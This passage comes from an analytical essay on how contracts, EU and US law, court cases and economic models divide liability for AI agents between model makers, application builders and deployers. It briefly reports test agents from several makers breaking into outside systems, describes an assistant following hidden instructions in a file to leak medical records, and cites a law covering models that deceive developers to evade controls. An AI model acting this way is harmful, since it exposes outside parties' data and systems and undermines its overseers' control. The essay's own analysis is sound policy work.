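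For ordinary customers, contracts left deployers with most of a large loss well before Nadella's essay. OpenAI's cap of 12 months' fees was in place by May 2025, and by August 2026 Microsoft was making customers responsible for the agents they built. The October newsletter's claim that liability would "now sit with buyers" was largely right about who pays under these contracts, but the arrangement wasn't new. The claimant whose medical records leaked never agreed to any of these caps, and they don't limit what a court could order OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to pay that person.

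## How the law divides duties between makers and deployers

Legislation and the courts determine what companies owe to regulators and to people outside their contracts. In the European Union, one law, the AI Act, assigns a role to most companies in the AI supply chain. The United States has no federal equivalent. A few states regulate the largest model makers, while businesses that use AI are mostly subject to older laws on negligence and discrimination.

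### Roles in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, from an AI system, the finished product that people use. A company that develops either one and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider", so the term covers both model makers and application builders. In the office-assistant example, OpenAI might be the provider of the model, and Microsoft is the provider of the assistant. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" other than for personal purposes, which includes the insurer.

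Makers of general-purpose models already have legal duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires them to document how they trained and tested a model and to give regulators the records on request. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Makers of open-weight models with a free licence can skip the documentation, unless the model is among the most powerful.

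The information goes to Microsoft, and for an ordinary office assistant, the Act doesn't require Microsoft to pass it on to the insurer. If a maker withholds the information, a builder such as Microsoft can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, but the insurer can't use this channel because it isn't a downstream provider.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce large-scale risks from its development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the same rule of thumb as before, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 would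 pass that mark if it were trained on more than 10^25 ÷ (6 × 35 billion), or about 48 trillion tokens. That is a large but plausible amount for a recent model, so Microsoft may have these duties too.

### The stop button

Nadella's emergency brake has been in European legislation since 2024, although the rule does not apply yet. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee and interrupt them, with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Nadella doesn't mention a safe state. An assistant that halted after paying a claim but before marking it as paid might well fail this requirement.

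Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for the means of oversight, a question Nadella leaves open. The provider can build the controls into the product, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Microsoft would therefore have to supply the stop button, and the insurer would have to authorize a suitably trained person to use it.

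Deployers of high-risk systems must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- suspend its use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it is dangerous even when people use it as instructed;
- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An insurer can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial law. Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", which weakens the logging duty because Microsoft holds much of what an investigator would want.

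Most office assistants won't be high-risk under the Act. The category covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring a person's credit, and pricing life or health insurance for individuals. Writing letters about car insurance claims isn't on the list, even if the assistant can open thousands of medical records. The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, whereas Nadella focuses on what it can access and do. His approach seems better for agents, because an agent with a harmless purpose and broad permissions can do a lot of damage.

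### When a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the insurer starts using Microsoft's assistant to set premiums for individual life insurance. Microsoft sold the assistant for general office work, but the insurer has changed its purpose to one on the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the insurer therefore counts as the provider of a high-risk system. It must ensure that the system has a proper stop control, put it through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), and register it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these duties and others, including an EU declaration of conformity and the CE mark.

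A company can also become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* warns employers about this because those dissatisfied with the hiring software on the market may customise it.

This is the clearest case of responsibility moving from one company to another, because the insurer replaces Microsoft as the provider of that system. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, Microsoft would have to give the insurer enough technical documentation to check compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the assistant fails, and provide targeted access for testing. That is much of what the insurer couldn't get when it first bought the product.

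But Microsoft owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that the assistant is not to become a high-risk system. One sentence in the product's documentation could leave the insurer with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. This exception is fair to a seller whose customer ignores a plain warning, but it also gives every seller a reason to include the warning, whether or not the seller expects customers to obey it.

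The model maker keeps its duties however its model is used, so OpenAI would still have to document and test the model the insurer used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of retraining that uses a third of the original model's training compute, the same fraction that Microsoft uses in its own framework.

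### What applies now

The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. The dates below come from Holistic AI's *Article 113* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

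| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must tell people that they are AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and insurance pricing, including the stop button, the deployer's duties and the change from deployer to provider |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI built into regulated products |

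When Nadella published his essay, the AI Act already bound model makers but required little of most deployers. He was urging businesses to do voluntarily, for every agent, what European law will require for a limited set of uses starting 14 months after the essay.

Which authority supervises a product also depends on who made its model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices when one company provides both the model and the product. National authorities handle most other products. A Microsoft assistant might therefore come under the AI Office when it runs on an MAI model and under a national authority when it runs on Claude. Copilot can switch between the two from one task to the next, so how supervision would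 work in practice still has to be settled.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office can demand information from a model maker, evaluate a model directly and request access to it, including its source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed the hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

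OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and how makers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

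Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

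The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers think this exclusion puts them outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 requires makers to deal with risks from a model's development, and that requirement would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

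The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission much, because the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory and neither company meant its agents to reach real targets. The companies' defence would be weaker for any model already on sale when it was tested. If the defence succeeds, the Act will give outsiders like Hugging Face little protection when makers test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

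### An injured person who can't tell who was at fault

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it has no scheme to compensate people injured by an AI system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more for them. It extends strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, to stand-alone software, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

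Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a correction to the official text moved this date by a day, though many summaries say "after 9 December". Software already on sale stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Replacing the model in an existing office assistant might be enough.

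Suppose a health insurer's AI assistant marks a request for an urgent operation as routine, and the delay injures the patient. The model may have misread the file, or Microsoft's harness may have cut off the last page. The patient can't inspect either, but in an ordinary negligence case they would have to choose a company to sue and show that it had been careless.

Under the directive, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. They can sue Microsoft as the manufacturer of the assistant. If the model was defective, they can also sue its maker as the manufacturer of a component. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that several companies can be jointly and severally liable, which means the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them. If both companies are liable and Microsoft pays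 the full amount, it can try to recover some or all of the money from the model maker, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the result.

Other rules help patients who lack evidence. Once a patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. This last rule may be the most important in the directive when nobody can trace a model's errors to a line of code.

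A manufacturer owes the patient the same compensation even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective assistant followed instructions hidden in a file, neither the attacker's role nor the insurer's careless settings would reduce the patient's claim against Microsoft. A company can't limit this liability by contract either.

The directive shifts responsibility towards the companies that make the product. As a user of the assistant, the insurer is not liable as a manufacturer unless it has substantially modified the assistant or taken on another role, such as importing it. If the assistant worked properly but the insurer gave it bad instructions, the product was not defective, and the patient would need a different kind of claim. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that liability otherwise remains largely a matter of national law. The Commission proposed a separate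 directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also has large gaps in its coverage. It applies only to damage suffered by natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position can't use it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or to data that people don't use professionally. A business that lost $10 million through mistaken payments would get nothing under the directive, and neither would a software investor if an agent deleted their working database.

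A leak of private records doesn't count as damage by itself either, but the claimant in the original example can seek compensation under the EU's general data protection law, which covers breaches of the rules on handling people's data, including any distress they cause. The claim would first be against the insurer, which decided how and why to use the data. Microsoft could also be liable if it had broken its own duties as a data processor or ignored the insurer's instructions. European law can therefore put the main burden on the maker for a physical injury and on the deployer for a leak, even when both result from a single incident.

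### American laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

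Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or the kind of catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. MAI-Thinking-1 almost certainly used less, so that model alone would not bring Microsoft under the law.

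New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could give the insurer better evidence than a system card, depending on how much of them becomes public.

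None of these laws regulates a business merely because it uses a frontier model. They also deal mainly with catastrophes, so a company could comply fully while its model regularly sent claims letters to the wrong people.

### Rules that reach users of AI

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. If a Californian insurer's agent forwarded the records, the insurer, Microsoft and the model maker could not escape a claim by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

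AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't determine who pays. Each company can still argue that its actions didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. The claimant still needs a legal basis for the case, such as negligence. Even so, the law comes close to Nadella's main claim and extends it to makers as well as customers.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, which would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Legislators delayed its start from February 2026 to the end of June, then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. It requires developers to give deployers documentation, and deployers to tell people about the use of automated tools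 in important decisions and explain unfavourable results.

Courts are already applying existing law to AI. The best-known case about a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't give such refunds after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page on the airline's website that said so.

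Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

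The case is weaker support for Nadella than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, so the tribunal never considered whether a supplier should share the cost. But its reasoning would apply easily to the insurer's assistant, since a claimant who relied on a wrong letter about their policy shouldn't have to care whether a person or a model wrote it.

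*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, tests whether a supplier can also be held responsible. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

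In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims against Workday proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts for them, if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet, which plays no part in the decision. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's system may have screened out since September 2020. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that only existing employees, not job applicants, could bring that kind of age claim.

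These rulings concern whether the case may go ahead, and none found that Workday's software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, the supplier would be an additional defendant, and the employers would remain liable under the same laws. The theory also depends on what the software does. An insurer's assistant that only drafted letters would look like an ordinary tool, but one that rejected claims by itself would look more like Workday's software as Mobley describes it. Application builders may therefore take on more legal risk as they give their agents more authority, even if their contracts say the customer is in charge.

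### The draft SAFE AI Act

Congress may go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one of three major proposals before it, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

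A rule like this would fit the summer's break-ins well. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no way to supervise its agents, so it makes sense that the company running them should pay. The insurer's case is harder. If hidden text led its assistant to forward medical records, the model maker would not have intended the leak, and the insurer and Microsoft would both have helped make it possible. Making the maker liable for everything a customer's agent does by mistake would give it a strong incentive to train safer models, but it would also have to pay for risks it couldn't see. Legislators would need to settle how much of the loss the maker could recover from a careless deployer.

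### Who owes which duty

The table gives the main duties in the laws and cases above.

| Party | EU AI Act | EU product liability | North American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Now: document the model and inform builders. For the most powerful models, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Liable if a defective model makes the product defective | Safety frameworks and incident reports in California now, and in New York from 2027; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
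| Application builder | From December 2027, for high-risk uses: provide a stop control and other means of oversight | Liable for a defective product | Possibly liable for discrimination, if the theory in *Mobley* succeeds |
| Host | No separate role for only running a model | Depends on whether it also makes, imports or sells the product | No duty under the frontier laws for hosting alone |
| Deployer | From December 2027, for high-risk uses: assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend use and keep logs | Usually not liable, unless it substantially modifies the product | Can't blame the AI's autonomy in California; liable for its chatbot's statements in *Moffatt* |

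The law mostly supports Nadella's central point. Regardless of what the model maker promised, Air Canada couldn't disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, a Californian business can't defend itself by blaming its AI agent, and a European deployer of a high-risk system will have to monitor it and stop using it if it becomes dangerous.

The law differs from the essay on who must provide the means of control. Nadella tells organisations to make sure they can stop a model. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act will require the provider to make that possible before the product goes on sale. Other rules shift responsibility further towards model makers. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply, while its main duties for deployers don't start until December 2027. The American frontier laws apply only to makers, and the Product Liability Directive makes them liable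 for some injuries regardless of what their customers did.

Most of these rules add duties for makers or deployers without reducing the other party's. The main exception is Article 25, which relieves the original provider of its duties as provider when a customer turns its product to a high-risk use. None of the laws discussed here requires model diversity, one of Nadella's principles, so a European insurer could price every life policy with a single model and still comply.

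Nadella's advice could also conflict with Article 26, which will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. If the assistant needs the full claim file to work properly, according to those instructions, but the insurer's security team wants to withhold the medical records, the insurer should ask Microsoft for written agreement before withholding them.

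## Which division of responsibility prevents the most harm

The law gives duties to both makers and deployers, but legislators can change how those duties are divided, and so can large customers when they negotiate contracts. Economists have a standard way to compare the options. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. On this view, a precaution is worth taking only if it prevents more harm than it costs.

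### A $1 million accident

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models an accident that an injurer and a victim can each make less likely. The same method works for a model maker and a deployer. Let x be what the maker spends on care, y what the deployer spends, and L the loss if an accident happens. The chance of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more. The best x and y minimize the total cost, x + y + p(x, y)L.

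Suppose hidden instructions in a claim file could make the insurer's office assistant cause a $1 million loss. The maker can spend $15,000 per customer training the model to resist such instructions, and the insurer can spend $10,000 on permission checks. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
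| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Maker only | $15,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Deployer only | $10,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $35,000 |

Both precautions are worth paying for, because each saves more than it costs even when the other is already in place. The maker's training costs $15,000 and reduces the expected loss by another $20,000, while the insurer's checks cost $10,000 and reduce it by another $30,000.

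If the deployer bears every loss, as it nearly does under the standard contracts, the maker has no direct financial reason to spend the $15,000. The insurer still buys its checks, and the total is $40,000. If the maker bears every loss, the insurer has no reason to buy checks, and the total is $55,000. With these numbers, the deployer is the better choice if only one party can be liable, but both arrangements cost more than the $35,000 total the two could reach together.

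Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This works well when one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, but less well for AI agents, because a model's maker can't set the permissions an insurer gives its agent, and the insurer can't retrain the model.

### Why splitting the loss may not work

If the maker and deployer in this example split every loss in half, the maker would still do nothing, because its training would cost $15,000 and save it only $10,000, half of the $20,000 total. The training pays for itself only if the maker bears at least 75% of each loss, and the deployer's checks pay for themselves only if the deployer bears at least a third. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no fixed split gives both of them enough reason to take care.

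A negligence rule can lead both parties to take precautions when splitting the loss doesn't. Suppose the maker pays the whole loss if it skipped the training and nothing if it didn't. If the deployer is careful, skipping the training saves the maker $15,000 but exposes it to an expected loss of $30,000, so it trains the model. The deployer then bears any loss that still occurs, so it buys the checks. Shavell reports the same result for several versions of negligence, and for strict liability if a careless victim can't recover damages.

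These rules depend on a court knowing the right level of care, which generally requires knowing p(x, y), and nobody knows that function for an AI agent. If courts often misjudge how much care is enough, companies may spend too little on it, or too much to guard against a mistaken verdict. Shavell also notes that a negligence rule doesn't cover behaviour that courts find hard to include in their standard, such as research and development. A maker could therefore satisfy a court with ordinary safety training and have no legal reason to pay for the harder alignment research that Nadella sets aside.

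Liability caps weaken the incentive further. Under the $600,000 cap from the earlier contract example, the training would reduce the maker's expected payments by at most $12,000, so it would not be worth $15,000 to the maker even if every customer won its case.

The deployer could pay the maker to take care instead. The training is worth $20,000 to a careful insurer and costs $15,000, so a price of $17,000 would leave both better off. But the insurer has few ways to check that the maker did the work, and its own accident record wouldn't help much. With its checks in place, the insurer has a 97% chance of an accident-free year without the maker's training and 99% with it. Over ten years the chances are 74% and 90%, so even a decade without accidents would be weak evidence that the maker did the training. A warranty would work better, because a maker that had to pay for accidents would lose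 money by skipping the training.

### The effect of more customers

The $15,000 for training is an average. A maker trains a model once and sells it to everyone, while each deployer has to set up its own permissions. Suppose the training programme costs $15 million in total and the other numbers stay the same.

| Customers | Maker's cost per customer | Total with maker's care only | Total with deployer's care only | Total with both |
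|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $41,500 | $40,000 | $21,500 |
| 100,000 | $150 | $40,150 | $40,000 | $20,150 |

If deployers are careful, the programme saves $20,000 per customer, so it is worthwhile once the maker has more than 750 customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more. But the deployers' checks remain worthwhile however many customers the maker has.

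Having more customers also makes it easier to share the loss. At 10,000 customers, the training is worth its cost to the maker even if it bears only 7.5% of each loss, so an even split would now give both sides enough reason to take care. A large maker's share can therefore be fairly small, but it can't be close to zero. Even the $600,000 cap would leave a strong enough incentive if injured customers usually won their claims. If only one in ten did, the training would save the maker $1,200 per customer, which is again less than it costs. Shavell's answer is to raise damages when injurers often escape liability, whereas a cap limits them.

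*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a fuller version of this market, in which one maker sells a model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the maker still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. The maker's return on that investment grows with the number of firms, and with enough firms, the maker may invest so much that the firms invest nothing.

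However, each firm negotiates its own fee, and the maker captures only part of the benefit it creates, so it may invest less in safety than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for. A firm that paid extra would also make its rivals' AI safer. Tsoy also finds that the maker invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, as makers usually do for direct access to their models.

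A company like Microsoft, which buys models on behalf of many customers at once, could demand safety work that no single insurer could afford and spread the cost across its customers. Whether it does this is not public.

### When rules for deployers backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. Their model has a general maker and a specialist that adapts the maker's AI for a particular use, as Microsoft does for office work. The moves come in this order:

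1. The regulator announces a minimum for the maker, the specialist or both.
2. The maker and the specialist bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The maker builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises the product to its final level of safety, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, and they divide it as agreed.

Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The table applies the paper's formulas to an equal split of revenue.

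| Minimum level of safety | Maker builds to | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the maker and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.38, the maker can stop investing in safety, because it knows the specialist will do the work rather than lose the business. The maker loses some revenue but saves more by not investing. The specialist then pays for all the safety, and the product is almost a quarter less safe than with no rule.

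The minimum backfires only when it is weak, between 0.375 and 0.50 in this example. Below 0.375, the maker does better by carrying on as before. Above 0.50, the minimum makes the product safer, though the maker contributes very little and the specialist may earn nothing.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The effect also appears when the companies bargain over their shares. With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the maker ends up with about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. In a simulation with three specialists, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

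With suitable rules for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would with no rules. Without rules, each company wants the other to invest more in safety but can't rely on its promise to do so. Rules make these promises credible, so companies can have an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers can see how safe the product is and pay accordingly, that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and that harm to outsiders doesn't affect either company's profit. It also assumes that the model has only one maker, so the specialist can't switch to a safer supplier. Most importantly, it assumes that safety is a single quantity and that the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves out. That is realistic for filters that block offensive text, which either company can add. It is less realistic for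 resistance to hidden instructions, because an insurer's checks would not make the model itself less likely to follow them. If the specialist couldn't fill the gap, it couldn't meet the minimum, and a maker that cut back would lose the revenue.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum for the firms never backfires by reducing what the maker invests, although a very strict one might make firms give up on AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's maker also chooses its level of safety before it negotiates a price, so it can still hope to charge more for a safer model. Neither economic model covers the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws deal with. Regulators should therefore check whether a minimum would backfire, but nobody has shown that this happens in practice.

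Nadella did not propose a legal minimum, but his advice could have a similar effect on makers if enough customers followed it. The EU's AI Act is closer to the last row of the table, since it gives duties to both makers and deployers.

### How ready deployers are

Nadella's plan also requires deployers to act. In several 2026 surveys, businesses reported whether they could control their agents. The figures below come from Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk*, Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys*, American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* and Rallies' *IBM Study*. Figures from the consulting firm Deloitte come from a summary by the software developer SoluLab.

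| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Training and certificates for IT auditors | Over 600 IT and business professionals in Europe | 59% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident; 21% could do it within half an hour |
| Deloitte | Consulting | 3,235 business leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a mature way of governing agents |
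| Kiteworks | Data security software | 459 organisations | 26% restrict agents to authorised tasks and data; 21% can automatically cut off a misbehaving agent |
| Wolters Kluwer | Compliance software and services | 230 US banking professionals | 34% said their bank was least prepared on kill switches |
| IBM | AI, software and consulting | 2,000 technology executives in 33 countries or regions | Two-thirds answer for AI systems they don't fully control |

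The 21% figure appears three times by coincidence, since the questions were different. Every sponsor also sells something to companies worried about their controls. Small changes in wording matter a great deal. In *The 35% Problem*, Wondrasek compares two surveys. In one, by the AI company Writer, 35% of organisations could not shut down a rogue agent. In the other, a Kiteworks survey of 225 security leaders, 60% lacked the controls to stop one quickly. Wondrasek warns that Writer's method is unverified.

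Headlines can also exaggerate the problem. American Banker got its 72% by adding the bankers who named kill switches as their weakest area to those who named reporting AI failures. A bank could have a kill switch and still consider it its weakest area.

Still, no survey cited here found that most businesses were ready. Even the best-prepared fifth in ISACA's poll might need up to half an hour to stop an AI system, long enough for an agent acting every two seconds to take 900 actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes agent incidents as common in large organisations. According to The Paypers, a survey by the alliance found that only 11% of respondents automatically block an agent that exceeds its permitted scope, while 24% require only a log entry.

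The organisations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in a year, of which 17%, or about nine, were serious. According to Rallies, those that built controls into their systems reported 25% fewer incidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence that controls help, since well-run companies may have fewer incidents for other reasons. Better monitoring could also raise the count by revealing incidents that other companies miss.

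The slower businesses are to follow Nadella's advice, the more valuable the maker's precautions become. In the accident example with 1,000 customers, suppose 21% of deployers have permission checks and the rest have none. The maker's training then lowers the average total cost per deployer from $87,400 to $50,800. Net of its own cost, the training saves $5,000 at a deployer with checks and $45,000 at one without.

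Deployers may be improving. Most of these surveys predate the control products Microsoft released in the autumn, and businesses had little time to prepare for a technology that spread so fast. But deployers may also be falling behind as their use of agents grows. Deloitte found that 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027.

### Small deployers

These surveys mostly describe organisations large enough to have security teams and technology executives. Wolters Kluwer's survey included community banks, but its overall figures don't distinguish them from large banks. A local insurance broker with 12 employees may have nobody who can write a permission rule or read a log.

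Small businesses also have less financial reason to pay for checks. Suppose the broker could lose $100,000 from an accident instead of $1 million, but the checks still cost $10,000. Reducing the risk from 10% to 3% would save it $7,000 on average, so it would rationally skip them. The broker would make the same choice if an accident could cost its clients $1 million but the business had only $100,000 to lose, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. Making such a business legally liable for the full loss does little to prevent harm and leaves injured clients with most of their losses.

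Shavell lists several remedies, one of which is to make another party liable if it has some control over the one that can't pay. For a small deployer, the other party would usually be the application builder. A builder that spent $10 million on safe default permissions and a stop button for 10,000 small customers would spend $1,000 per customer, a tenth of what the broker would pay for its own checks. Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation and minimum assets for anyone who wants to take part in a risky activity. Compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose as minimum assets, but it might keep small businesses from using agents.

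Nadella's essay does not distinguish between large and small deployers. His principle of independent controls could work for the broker only if the builder supplied simple controls with sensible defaults. Most small businesses cannot carry out two of his other principles, model diversity and continuous testing, unless the builder does the work for them.

### Blame for whoever is nearest

People may blame someone other than the party that could have prevented the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

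An emergency brake could put someone in that position. If an agent takes 150 actions before anyone can stop it, an investigator may still ask why the authorised person didn't use the brake sooner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly criticises current liability rules for exposing the supervisor who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error. It applies Shavell's work to the whole supply chain and warns that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention.

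*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes a related problem in which each company can see only part of the chain and has difficulty knowing what lies beyond its "accountability horizon". A claimant can see the insurer and perhaps Microsoft's name on the assistant, but may have no idea which company trained the model, so it is natural for them to blame the company they can see.

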